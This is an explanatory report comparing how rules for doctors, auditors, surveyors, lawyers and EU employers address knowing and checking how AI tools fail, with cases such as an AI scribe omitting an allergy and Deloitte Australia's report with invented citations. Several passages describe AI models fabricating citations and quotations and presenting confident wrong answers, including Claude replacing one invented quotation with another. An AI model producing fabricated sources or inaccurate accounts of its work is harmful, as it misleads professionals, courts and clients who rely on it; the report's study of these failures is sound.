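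Ahpra explains that Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration usually doesn't regulate AI scribes, because they have a general purpose and no therapeutic use. In the United States, the FDA has no authority over many AI tools because they fall outside the definition of a medical device. A hospital may therefore start using a scribe that nobody independent of the vendor has examined. Ahpra says that a regulator's approval of a tool doesn't change the practitioner's duty to apply human judgment.

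### A missing drug allergy

Suppose a patient with a chest infection tells her doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell. The doctor prescribes a different antibiotic. The hospital's AI scribe drafts a fluent note with the right symptoms, examination and prescription, but leaves out the allergy. The doctor reads the note, finds nothing wrong and signs it. Two months later a colleague relies on the note and prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

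The doctor could have caught the omission only by comparing the note with another source, such as the recording, the patient's allergy list or the doctor's own memory of the visit. The same is true of the lease summary that omits the tenant's right to end the lease.

The hospital had the first chance to prevent this. Under the guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI, it should have asked the vendor about known limitations and tested the scribe, for instance by comparing its output with "a set of known parameters". It could have run the scribe on 100 recorded visits in which the patient mentions an allergy and counted how many of the notes include the allergy. The guidance doesn't specify that test, so a hospital that measured only transcription accuracy could say it had done some validation. Ahpra would also have expected the practitioner or the organisation to test the scribe before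 clinical use. AMA policy would have called for the hospital to adopt rules for generative AI that address incorrect and incomplete answers.

FSMB expects the hospital to educate its doctors about the tool, and the doctors to take regular accredited courses on AI's benefits and risks. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the AMA adopted a policy in June 2026 that training is "highly recommended" before anyone uses AI in the medical record, and that it should cover the harms an AI-generated document could cause. This policy comes closest to addressing the problem, but a course that covered only hallucination would have taught the doctor to look for things the patient never said, when the danger was something she did say.

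The disclosure duties would have done less to prevent the error. Ahpra would have required the patient's informed consent before the scribe recorded her, and FSMB also expects consent, but getting consent would not have put the allergy back in the note. The AMA's policy of documenting AI use in the record might have helped a little, because the colleague would have known that software drafted the note and might have asked about allergies again.

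All of the guidance addressed to doctors required the doctor to review the draft before signing, so signing it unread would plainly have fallen short. The case is harder if the doctor read the draft but missed the gap. FSMB wants doctors to ensure that "the data captured is accurate", which, read literally, doesn't cover information the scribe failed to capture. Ahpra makes practitioners responsible for the "accuracy and relevance" of the record. A board would probably treat a missing allergy as a failure under either wording, but a doctor could follow the wording literally without ever checking whether an allergy had been left out.

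The Texas statute's duty to review applies to practitioners who use AI "for diagnostic purposes", so it may not apply if this doctor used only an AI scribe. If the doctor also used AI to suggest diagnoses, the duty to review "all records" arguably covers the scribe's notes. An earlier version of the bill, as summarised by the Texas Legislature, would have required review to ensure that the data was "accurate and properly managed", much like FSMB's wording. According to Texas Legislature records, a later amendment replaced that test with the Medical Board's standards. If those standards call for a complete record, the final wording deals with omissions better than the earlier version did.

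Finally, suppose the hospital's audits had shown that the scribe was leaving out patients' allergies, and nobody had told the doctors. Under AMA policy, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and reduce it, which here points to the hospital or the vendor. But the AMA is still lobbying for that position, and a medical board could still discipline only the doctor.

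## What accountants and auditors must know and check

Large audit firms already have a central team that tests software before staff rely on it, which is what the hospital in the penicillin example needed. Auditors also work under a rule about evidence that predates generative AI and probably governs its use more than anything regulators have written about AI since.

An auditor examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they contain material misstatements, meaning errors large enough to matter to investors. Many accountants instead prepare tax returns, keep books or advise management, and their duties come mainly from a code of ethics.

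### The international ethics code

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code that binds accountants only where a national body adopts it. In April 2023 it issued revisions to the code on technology. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, adopted them with local changes in its *Final Pronouncement*, and Singapore's accountancy institute, ISCA (2023), proposed adopting them from December 15, 2024.

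Under the revised code, an accountant who intends to use a technology's output must first determine whether that use is appropriate for the purpose. The accountant should consider how heavily they will rely on the output, whether anyone has tested the technology for that purpose, whether the inputs are suitable, and how the firm controls and updates the tool. They should also consider whether they can understand and explain the technology, or have access to an expert who can.

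That last factor resembles the "reasonable understanding" in the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, but here it's only one of several. Suppose an accountant uses a chatbot to sort a client's 900 receipts into tax categories. That may be fine if the accountant will review the results, and unacceptable if the totals go straight into a tax return, even though the accountant knows the same amount about the chatbot in both cases.

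The code also warns accountants about automation bias by name.

### Relevant and reliable evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Auditors of these companies must gather enough relevant and reliable evidence to support their opinion. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim being tested. Its reliability depends on where it came from and how the auditor got it.

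If a company reports a $2 million sale on December 30, a contract signed in November may be reliable, but it is barely relevant to whether the goods left the warehouse before the year ended. A shipping record is relevant, but the auditor needs to know who kept it and whether anyone at the company could have altered it.

The PCAOB updated these standards for data analysis in its *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024). Companies often give auditors electronic records that they received from outsiders, such as purchase orders. The auditor must now find out where such records came from and how the company handled them, then either test whether the company changed them or test its controls over them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved the amendments in its *Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024). The changes apply to financial years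 beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), so for most companies the 2026 audit is the first affected.

The PCAOB's amendments don't specifically address AI or set out how firms should evaluate their tools. They still constrain an auditor who uses AI, because the duty concerns the evidence, whatever produced it. If a tool reads 3,000 sales contracts and picks 40 for the auditor to test, the auditor must also determine whether there is a "reasonable possibility" that the items left out contain a material misstatement. Even perfect testing of the 40 doesn't settle that, so the auditor needs some reason to believe that the tool would have picked the risky contracts, or other evidence about the remaining 2,960.

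Having to justify relying on an AI tool's output is different from having to understand the tool, and an auditor can sometimes do the first while knowing very little about AI. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, gives an example in *AI in audit* (2025). A team uses a language model to research a company's business environment, then checks all of its output against the sources it cites. The FRC accepts that the firm may then document less about the tool, because the checking makes the use of AI matter less. An auditor who knows a lot about language models but can't explain why a particular summary should be trusted doesn't have usable evidence.

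Auditors especially need to understand a tool when they can't quickly check its output. If software selects 40 contracts out of 3,000, an auditor won't reread all 3,000 to confirm that it chose the right ones, so the auditor has to judge the selection largely by how the tool works and how it performed in tests.

The auditor in the FRC's research example would overlook an omission, such as a lawsuit against the company, unless they knew to look for one, as with the allergy missing from the scribe's note. So the evidence rule does, in effect, require auditors to know how AI tools fail, but only where a check depends on that knowledge.

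The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) discusses generative AI directly, but it is not a rule. The firms that PCAOB staff interviewed, most of them large, were using generative AI mainly for administrative work and research, and some barred it from audit procedures. Some firms said that whoever uses a tool remains responsible for the results, and that supervisors should review the work as diligently as if AI had not been used.

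Reviewing AI output as diligently as a trainee's work is a sensible minimum, but the same review could easily miss the errors that AI tools introduce. A manager who has reviewed trainees' memos for 15 years has learned where trainees go wrong. They usually write vaguely about an accounting standard they don't understand, but a language model may write a clear and confident paragraph about a provision that doesn't exist.

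### How firms certify tools

In the UK, the quality management standard ISQM (UK) 1 makes the firm responsible for obtaining, maintaining and using suitable technology. Large firms meet this requirement partly through certification, in which a central team tests a tool, approves it for use in audits and makes sure staff get guidance on it. The PCAOB covers firms' technology in a separate quality control standard, QC 1000.

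The FRC wrote its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) for these central teams. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the guidance is the first of its kind from any audit regulator and was not a response to deficiencies found in audits. It adds no new requirements, as the FRC leaves the choice and extent of safeguards to firms' professional judgment.

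The FRC sorts deficiencies in a language model's output into hallucinations, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies, and treats the misuse of good output as a separate risk. In one example, a tool finds and summarises any leases in a set of contracts. An auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the contracts as a whole, so doesn't look for other obligations that the company should have recorded. Accuracy testing wouldn't prevent this, because the tool worked as designed.

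Certification covers a tool only for a particular use, so approval for summarising board minutes doesn't extend to reviewing contracts. The team should test ordinary cases, unusual ones and cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence. It may need to recertify the tool after an update. The US Federation of State Medical Boards expects doctors to know about a tool's training data, but the FRC accepts that even a large audit firm usually can't get this information from the developer. The FRC suggests the firm may need to test the outputs more thoroughly instead, which seems more realistic.

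Central testing reveals less when auditors write their own prompts, because the central team can't test those prompts in advance. A firm can require staff to use prompts from an approved library, or it can require closer review of the output.

The auditor on the job still has to confirm that the tool suits the client, that its input data is complete and accurate, and that the results make sense. An invented case in *AI in audit* shows how much that last check can require. A tool looks for possible fraud by flagging unusual journals (entries in a company's books). It flags some because their values are uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time. The audit team investigates and finds the values are correct.

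The team realises that if the flagged entries are normal, the similar ones that the tool passed over may be the odd ones, so it examines those too instead of dismissing the flags as false alarms. It finds that the company recorded the wrong description for the entries the tool passed over, although the transactions are genuine. To make this inference, the auditors needed to know that the tool compares each entry with the others, so a mistake that is common enough will look normal, but they didn't need to know the mathematics behind the model. They also needed the tool to show which features made an entry stand out, so the FRC has the firm in the example build that explanation in.

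Certification moves much of the work of learning about a tool to the central team, but the auditor remains responsible for the audit. *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies*, from the Scottish accountancy institute ICAS, stresses that ultimate responsibility "always rests with the human auditor". That is fair enough if the central team passes on what it learns, but an auditor who isn't told is in the same position as the doctor whose hospital knew that the scribe left out allergies.

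### When the auditor can stop reading

The FRC works through two imaginary tools that lead to very different amounts of human checking.

The first tool summarises the minutes of board meetings, which auditors read to learn about a company and its risks. It must cite the passage behind each statement, and the central team tests it on minutes from companies of various sizes and sectors. The auditor must still read the minutes. The firm considers a more elaborate system that might make this unnecessary, but doubts current models would be consistent enough and decides that reading is the more efficient safeguard. The summary helps the auditor focus and may include something they would have missed, but it saves less time than a buyer might hope.

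The second tool chooses which sales contracts to test. It looks for terms such as refunds and contingent payments, gives each contract a risk score, and selects those that score above a threshold. Nobody reviews every classification. The auditor tests the selected contracts in detail and considers whether the overall result fits what they know about the company. The tool can also refer a doubtful passage to a person.

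The firm checks the lower-stakes tool more closely, probably because its output is quicker to check. An auditor can read a year of board minutes in a few hours, but reading every contract would defeat the purpose of the tool. The FRC would also accept a higher risk of faulty output if the AI procedure left a lower overall risk of missing a material misstatement than what auditors would otherwise do. For example, a tool that reads 3,000 contracts with some mistakes may well find more problems than an auditor who reads 30 of them carefully.

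That reasoning depends heavily on the tests, since the firm uses their results to predict how the tool will perform on real clients. Suppose one client's contracts describe refunds as "goodwill credits" and the tool doesn't recognise the phrase. Those contracts would get low scores and probably stay out of the sample. The FRC's imaginary firm trains auditors to watch for signs that the other contracts are riskier than expected while they test the high-risk ones. But the selected contracts might contain no such sign. Reading a few randomly chosen low-scoring contracts would be a more direct check, but the FRC's example doesn't include it.

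### Whether firms measure the effect on audit quality

If certification works, firms that use certified tools should do better audits. But the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) had formal monitoring to quantify how automated tools affected audit quality. Where firms monitored tools, they mostly counted how many teams used the popular ones, typically for software licensing.

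The FRC also found that only two firms explicitly recorded a tool's limitations in their certification templates. Others said they passed this information on through training and guidance where relevant. But firms typically provided formal training only for tools they expected to be used on many audits. For other tools, they were more likely to give users written guidance or templates. Some older tools had never gone through formal certification.

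These findings cover automated tools in general, and they're old by the standards of AI. The firms supplied their information in the second quarter of 2024, when they were using generative AI for purposes such as chatbots but had not yet built it into the tools under review. They planned to adapt their certification to AI and may have started measuring quality since. The 2026 guidance doesn't require them to do so; the FRC says only that monitoring "may provide valuable information".

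A tool's effect on audit quality is hard to measure. A firm can't simply compare audits that used the tool with audits that didn't, because the clients will differ. But the FRC notes that during a limited release, teams often carry out the usual procedure in full alongside the AI one. A firm could record which problems each procedure found and which it missed. These records would be much better evidence than a count of users, though they wouldn't measure the quality of the whole audit.

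It is also unclear how much the auditor's knowledge matters. Accounting Today's *PCAOB posts technology in audit recommendations* reports that a group advising the PCAOB heard that some auditors lack skills in technology and AI. The group recommended research into whether auditors' technology literacy affects the quality of their audits.

### Deloitte Australia's refund

Deloitte Australia's best-known AI failure happened outside auditing. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the firm about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published the report in mid-2025. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist, including a book attributed to a colleague whose research he knew. The report also contained an invented quotation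 from a court judgment.

A corrected version appeared in October 2025. It removed the false references and disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used one of OpenAI's generative AI models. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

The refund settled a dispute between a supplier and its customer, and doesn't establish that anyone broke a professional rule. The standards on audit evidence didn't govern the report because, despite having "assurance" in its title, it wasn't an audit of financial statements. The most likely breach is of the duty of competence and due care in Australia's code for accountants, which follows the international one. Due care includes working thoroughly, and a thorough author would have opened the sources. But the code binds accountants, and a consulting team may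 include other people. A disciplinary body would need to know who was responsible for the references, whether that person was a member and what checks they made.

Deloitte failed in its checking and in making prompt disclosure to readers. Ignorance of AI is a poor explanation, because hallucinated citations were notorious by 2025 and someone at a firm of that size certainly knew about them.

The evidence rule also suggests why the department's reassurance was only partly convincing. Readers of the first version had been given false reasons for some of what they read and couldn't tell which parts were affected, even though the recommendations may have been right and the reviewers had other material to base them on.

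## Rules that name failure modes outright, and how the professions compare

Since March 9, 2026, a standard from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has explicitly required members to learn how AI tools fail. RICS members around the world value property, inspect buildings and advise on construction. The international accountants' code has no such explicit requirement. The European Union's AI Act requires employers of every kind to help their staff understand AI, although legislators softened that duty in July 2026.

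### The surveyors' standard

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) defines a failure mode as a "particular way in which an AI system might fail to perform its function". The definition is broad enough to cover omissions. A tool that lists a building's defects from photographs fails at its function if it leaves out a cracked lintel, even if every defect it does list is real.

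Surveyors who use AI to deliver their services must have at least a basic understanding of four things:

- the different types of AI system, including how they work, what their limits are and how they fail
- the risk that a system's output is wrong
- the inherent risk of bias
- how AI systems use data, and the risks this creates.

This minimum concerns types of AI, whereas the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 calls for lawyers to understand the specific tool they use. But the standard also requires "sufficient and appropriate knowledge" to use one's own systems responsibly. A surveyor might know that language models sometimes omit things but not that the firm's model reads only the first 50 pages of a document. That surveyor probably meets the minimum but doesn't know enough to use the tool responsibly.

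The standard lists only error and bias as failure modes. The UK Financial Reporting Council's guidance for audit firms is more specific about the errors to look for. Pullinger and Rowlands wrote the standard to cover conduct and left out the technical use of particular tools, and a detailed list would have become outdated quickly. But without one, two surveyors can both believe they know the failure modes while watching for different errors.

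The standard also acknowledges, without giving figures, that members' knowledge of AI is "uneven". A firm that has read this has little reason to assume that a qualified surveyor already knows how the tools fail.

RICS members and regulated firms have to comply with every provision in the standard that uses the word "must", which includes nearly all those on AI. RICS will take the standard into account in disciplinary cases, and it expects judges to do the same. Local legislation takes precedence over the standard if they conflict.

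Most of the duties apply only when AI output has a material impact on a surveying service. Examples include a summary that the surveyor relies on in a report and a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate. An email about parking reworded by a chatbot would presumably not count. Members who decide that their use of AI will have a material impact must record the decision and their reasons. They don't have to record a decision that it won't, so a surveyor who gets this wrong may leave no record of the mistake.

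### What surveying firms must record

RICS's summary assigns the baseline knowledge to individual members and most of the record-keeping to firms. Before a firm uses an AI system that will materially affect its services, it must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool. The assessment must consider the alternatives, the risk of error and bias, and the consequences if the system gets something wrong. A standing policy that the firm reviews periodically can cover many jobs.

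The firm must also keep a register of its AI systems, listing each system's purpose, date of first use and next review date. A separate risk register describes each risk, its likelihood and impact, and the firm's plan for managing it. The people who decide how the firm uses AI must review the risk register at least every quarter. Neither register has to record which version of a tool the firm uses, so an update that changes how the tool fails could go unnoticed until the next review.

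Firms must have policies that provide for relevant training at least once a year for everyone who buys or uses AI. They must also give staff guidance on identifying and reducing the risks. The standard doesn't specify that the training should cover failure modes, but a course that left them out would be hard to reconcile with what members have to know.

The rules on buying AI are weaker. A firm must ask the supplier in writing about:

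- the system's environmental impact
- who took part in developing it
- compliance with data and confidentiality laws
- permissions for personal data
- the quality of the training data, including known gaps and risks of bias
- the supplier's liability.

The six questions don't cover how often the tool is wrong or how it usually fails, so a firm could get full answers to all of them and still know little about the failure modes its surveyors have to understand. The firm must record how far anyone has tested the tool in practice, but the standard doesn't set a minimum. If the supplier withholds information, the firm must enter the resulting risks in its register but can still buy the tool. Firms would do well to add a seventh question about known failure modes.

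### When a surveyor relies on an output

A surveyor or firm must decide whether each material output is reliable, and put the decision in writing. They must record any assumptions, the main concerns and the reasons for them, whether anything could reduce each concern, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A named, suitably qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise this written decision and accept responsibility for using the output. If the output isn't fit to use, the surveyor or firm must tell the client in writing and explain why.

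A surveyor might use a tool that analyzes drone photographs of a flat roof and recommends where to look for leaks. The surveyor might record the assumption that the photographs cover the whole roof, and the concern that the tool could miss water trapped under the waterproof layer because photographs show only the surface. Taking moisture readings in a few places the tool did not flag would reduce that concern. The surveyor might then conclude that the output is good enough for planning an inspection but can't establish that the roof is sound.

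A written decision like this is better evidence of understanding than a course certificate, because someone who didn't know how the tool fails would struggle to write much beyond "AI can make mistakes". But firms will produce templates, and a surveyor could paste the same three concerns into 200 reports, though anyone who read several of the decisions together would probably notice. The paperwork also gives surveyors a reason to call a use of AI immaterial, particularly if writing the decision takes more time than the tool saved.

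A firm that automates its outputs or produces them in high volume generally doesn't need to make a separate decision about each one. If a tool values 5,000 homes for a lender, the firm must instead check random samples at regular intervals. Pullinger and Rowlands call these "dip samples". The firm remains accountable for every valuation. Random selection matters because a surveyor who checked only the odd-looking valuations would miss errors in those that look normal. The standard doesn't say how large the samples should be or how many errors should make a firm stop using the tool.

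Before using AI, the surveyor must tell clients in writing when and for what purpose it will be used. The terms of engagement must also explain how to challenge the use of AI, how to seek redress, and whether the client can opt out. On request, the firm must provide information about the tool's limitations, the checks the firm made before using it, and the firm's decisions on its reliability. A client who suspects a bad valuation can therefore ask what the surveyor thought might go wrong with the tool.

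### The AI Act's literacy duty

Article 4 of the AI Act applies to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them. Under the definitions reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a deployer can be a company or an individual, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A sole practitioner in Paris who uses a chatbot for work is therefore a deployer. The Act may also apply to a New York law firm that sends AI-drafted advice to a client in Paris, because it covers output used in the EU.

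The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to make informed use of AI and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This is vaguer than failure-mode literacy, because an employee could know that AI carries risks and still not know which check to make.

From February 2, 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, according to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers on the original text, says that a company whose employees write advertisements with ChatGPT should inform them of specific risks such as hallucination. Just asking staff to read a tool's instructions might well be insufficient. But employers didn't have to measure what their staff knew, and they could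 document training with an internal record.

The penalties were also uncertain. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the Act's provisions on fines left out Article 4, though member states could add their own penalties.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act in its digital omnibus package. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act*, the proposal would have shifted responsibility for AI literacy to the Commission and member states. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept a weaker duty on providers and deployers. They must take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", taking account of their staff's knowledge and of how and on whom they will use the system. They don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

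According to the regulation's preamble, strict obligations didn't suit every organisation and created extra work, particularly for smaller businesses. The new Article 4 also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises on applying the Act, to adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

Suppose an accounting firm gives its staff a sensible course on hallucination, and one employee ignores it and sends a client an invented tax ruling. Under the original wording, a regulator could have asked whether that employee's AI literacy was sufficient, although the firm could have replied that it had done its best. Now the firm needs to show only that it took suitable measures, though a firm that had done nothing would still be in breach.

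The practical loss is probably modest, since the old text was already hedged and didn't require employers to test anyone. National authorities also never had the chance to enforce the stronger wording. They were due to start enforcing Article 4 in August, but the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The amended Act still requires member states to set penalties or other enforcement measures for any infringement, so national law could impose a fine for breaching Article 4. The Commission's AI Office can also fine the operators it supervises directly for breaching any provision that applies to them.

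### Automation bias in Article 14

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants and many AI medical devices. It would not normally cover a chatbot that helps a lawyer draft a brief. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names.

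Article 14 requires the developer to enable the overseer's awareness, but it doesn't require the overseer to actually be aware of anything. A developer might argue that a warning on the screen and a page in the manual are enough, whether or not anyone reads them.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the provision, argues that this focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. If a hospital allows only four minutes for each scan, a radiologist may lean on the software despite understanding automation bias well. The European Commission's *Article 26* addresses part of this problem by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which could reasonably include enough time.

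Neither article applies yet. The omnibus postponed both until December 2, 2027, for systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older, unchanged diagnostic tool that never had to meet Article 14.

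The omnibus also names failure modes outright, but in a duty that one company owes another. If a business adapts someone else's general chatbot to screen job applicants, the business becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer will have to tell that business about "known limitations and failure modes", unless the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A breach can lead to a fine. This provision gives ordinary users no such right, so a surveyor who must understand a tool's failure modes can't invoke it to make the vendor disclose them.

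### The professions compared

| Text | Legal force | Know | Check | Disclose | Firm's duties | How knowledge is shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers: ABA Opinion 512 | Advisory | What the specific tool can and can't do | Depends on the tool and task | At least a truthful answer if a client asks | Policies and training | No method set |
| Lawyers: California SB 574, from January 2027 | Statute | No express duty | AI output, through reasonable steps; every citation in a court filing | AI use in documents submitted to a court | No express duty | No method set |
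| Doctors: FSMB report | Advisory | Design, training data and outputs | AI-made records | Inform patients and get consent | Hospitals provide education and performance reports | Courses; reasons for following or rejecting advice |
| Doctors: Texas S.B. 1188 | Statute | No express duty | All AI-made records | Diagnostic use | No express duty | No method set |
| Accountants: IESBA code | Binding where adopted | Ability to understand the tool, or access to an expert, as one factor | Whether the use suits the purpose | Limits of the service, where appropriate | Controls over the tool, as one factor | No method set |
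| Auditors: PCAOB evidence standards | Binding | No express duty | Relevance and reliability of evidence | No AI-specific duty | Separate quality control standard | Indirectly, by justifying the evidence |
| Surveyors: Pullinger and Rowlands, for RICS | Binding on members and regulated firms | Types of AI, limits, failure modes, error, bias and data risks | Each material output, or random samples at high volume | AI use, to clients in writing and in advance | Assessments, registers, policies and annual training | Indirectly, through written decisions on reliability |
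| Employers: European Union, AI Act Article 4 | Binding | No fixed level | No duty in this article | No duty in this article | Measures to support staff literacy | No guaranteed level |

The binding texts mostly require professionals to check AI output, while the texts that call for the most knowledge are mostly advisory. The two statutes and the American audit standards don't expressly require anyone to understand an AI tool. The bar association's opinion and the medical boards' report do, but neither is binding. The accountants' code is in between, because it treats understanding as one factor in deciding whether to use a tool. Only the surveyors' standard binds individuals to learn how AI systems fail. Article 4 is also binding, but it puts the duty on the employer and sets no level for staff to reach.

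The most likely explanation is that checking is easier to enforce, because it leaves records that a disciplinary body can inspect. But people can easily choose the wrong check if the rules don't also require them to know how the tool fails.

None of these texts requires anyone to pass a test on how AI fails. Surveying firms must provide for annual training, but this may not change behaviour. The doctors' reasons and the surveyors' reliability decisions are better evidence of what people understand about these failures, because they concern a particular output. RICS could learn a good deal by collecting 200 of the surveyors' decisions and counting how many name a failure specific to the tool.

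## What a user should know about how current AI tools fail

The rules compared so far mostly leave professionals to find out which failures to look for. The failures described here can all occur in tools now on the market, from chatbots to agents, and a check that catches one will often miss another.

### Invented sources

Language models build citations from likely words, so an invented case can look as plausible as a real one. The way developers test and train models adds to the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites research by Kalai and colleagues showing that common scoring methods reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A model scores nothing for answering "I don't know", so it does better by guessing, since some guesses will be right.

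For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a brief with 30 citations would contain about two false ones on average. The true error rate is higher, because Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or its name and reference didn't match.

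To check a source, a user has to find it outside the tool and then open it, because a search can also turn up a fake. When Castel attached the fake "Varghese" opinion to his order in *Mata*, the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, initially imported its full text, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They removed it within days, but until then a lawyer who searched for the text could have found it, with links to other fake cases.

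A failed search doesn't prove that a source is fake. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. One AI checker, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and another, built on GPT-5, flagged 25%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues more generally that reported hallucination rates in law depend on how complete the reference database is. A lawyer who can't find a case cited by an AI tool should try a second database before concluding that the tool made it up.

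### Real sources that don't support the claim

A model can cite a real source but misstate its content. It may put quotation marks around a paraphrase, or describe a narrow ruling as a broad one. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Pennsylvania brief that cited a real defamation case, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a requirement that appears nowhere in the opinion.

By October 19, 2026, Charlotin's public tracker, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. According to Demir, 933 of them (42%) involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. That percentage isn't an error rate for any tool, because the tracker records only what courts noticed and reported. The problem goes back at least to *Mata*, for which the tracker lists seven misrepresentations of case law.

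Checking for fake cases, the usual lesson from *Mata* in 2023, does not catch false quotations attributed to real ones. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes how a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. Seven quotations in the brief either did not appear in the rulings cited or misrepresented them.

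The rulings existed, so a search for fake cases would have found nothing wrong. The clerk's check worked, but the lawyer mistakenly treated Claude's correction as another check. Without the text of the ruling, a model can only replace one invented quotation with another.

The same failure occurs in evidence and publishing. For a Maryland case in January 2026, Charlotin lists four misrepresented exhibits or submissions. OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026) reports that Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* contained several invented and misattributed quotations from ChatGPT and Claude. Deloitte Australia corrected the reference list in its report and, according to a note in the new version quoted by Willison (2025), also amended its summary of a real court proceeding because the summary contained errors.

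A user can check a quotation by searching the original for a distinctive run of words and reading the paragraphs around it. In a court opinion, those paragraphs will show whether the court was stating its own view or describing an argument it rejected. For a paraphrase, the user should be able to point to the sentence in the original that supports it. A doctor checking a treatment guideline would also need to confirm that the recommendation covers the kind of patient being treated.

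Software can do some of this work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents look for them. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were right. It found 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misrepresented holdings and 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Claude Opus 4.8, raised fewer false alarms (76.1% of its flags were right) but found only 62.8% of the errors. Both models are now out of date, so newer ones may well do better. On these figures, a lawyer still has to read the cited sources even when a checker finds no errors.

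### Relevant material left out

A summary has to omit most of its source, and a model tends to keep what summaries of similar documents usually contain, so it may leave out an unusual clause. Models can also miss details in very long documents.

Suppose a witness testifies on page 40 of a transcript that the traffic light was green, then takes it back on page 212. An AI summary includes only the first statement. A lawyer who checks every sentence of the summary against the transcript will find each one accurate, but may still miss the retraction.

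Checking for omissions has to start from the source, as with the allergy missing from the AI scribe's note. Before reading the summary, the lawyer can list the facts that would change the advice and search the transcript for each. An auditor could search a contract for "refund", "guarantee" and "terminate", although this will miss a refund clause that uses a different word. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes software that takes a similar approach and points reviewers to omissions as well as unsupported claims.

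A published omission rate for AI summaries would be of limited use to a firm, because it would depend on how long the tested documents were and which facts the testers thought important. The firm would learn more by comparing some of its own AI summaries with their sources.

### The wrong document, or no document

Many professional tools search a collection of documents first, then have a model write an answer from the passages they find. This design, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model less likely to invent things because it has real text to work from. But the search typically picks passages that resemble the question, and these can be out of date or about something else. A doctor treating a six-year-old might ask for the dose in the hospital's protocol and get an answer that exactly matches the adult version, with a working link to it.

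The best-known figures on such tools come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), which tested commercial legal research products, some of which vendors had marketed as free of hallucinations. The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. These figures cover incorrect answers and answers whose cited source doesn't support them, so *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* is wrong to describe them as the rate of fabricated citations. They are also out of date, because vendors have since changed their products and the models inside them.

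In October 2026, Demir tested something close to a failed search. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion that cited a case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model had to choose the right holding from a list or answer "none of the listed holdings". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made "none of the listed holdings" the right answer.

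Six generative models mostly chose a wrong holding anyway. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 37.8% of these questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in 67.1%, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81.1%, and the much older GPT-4o-mini, the worst of the six, in 85.6%. These are mostly cheap models, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models may do better. A multiple-choice question is also easier to score than a research memo. Still, the test suggests that a model may choose a wrong holding when the right document isn't in the search results.

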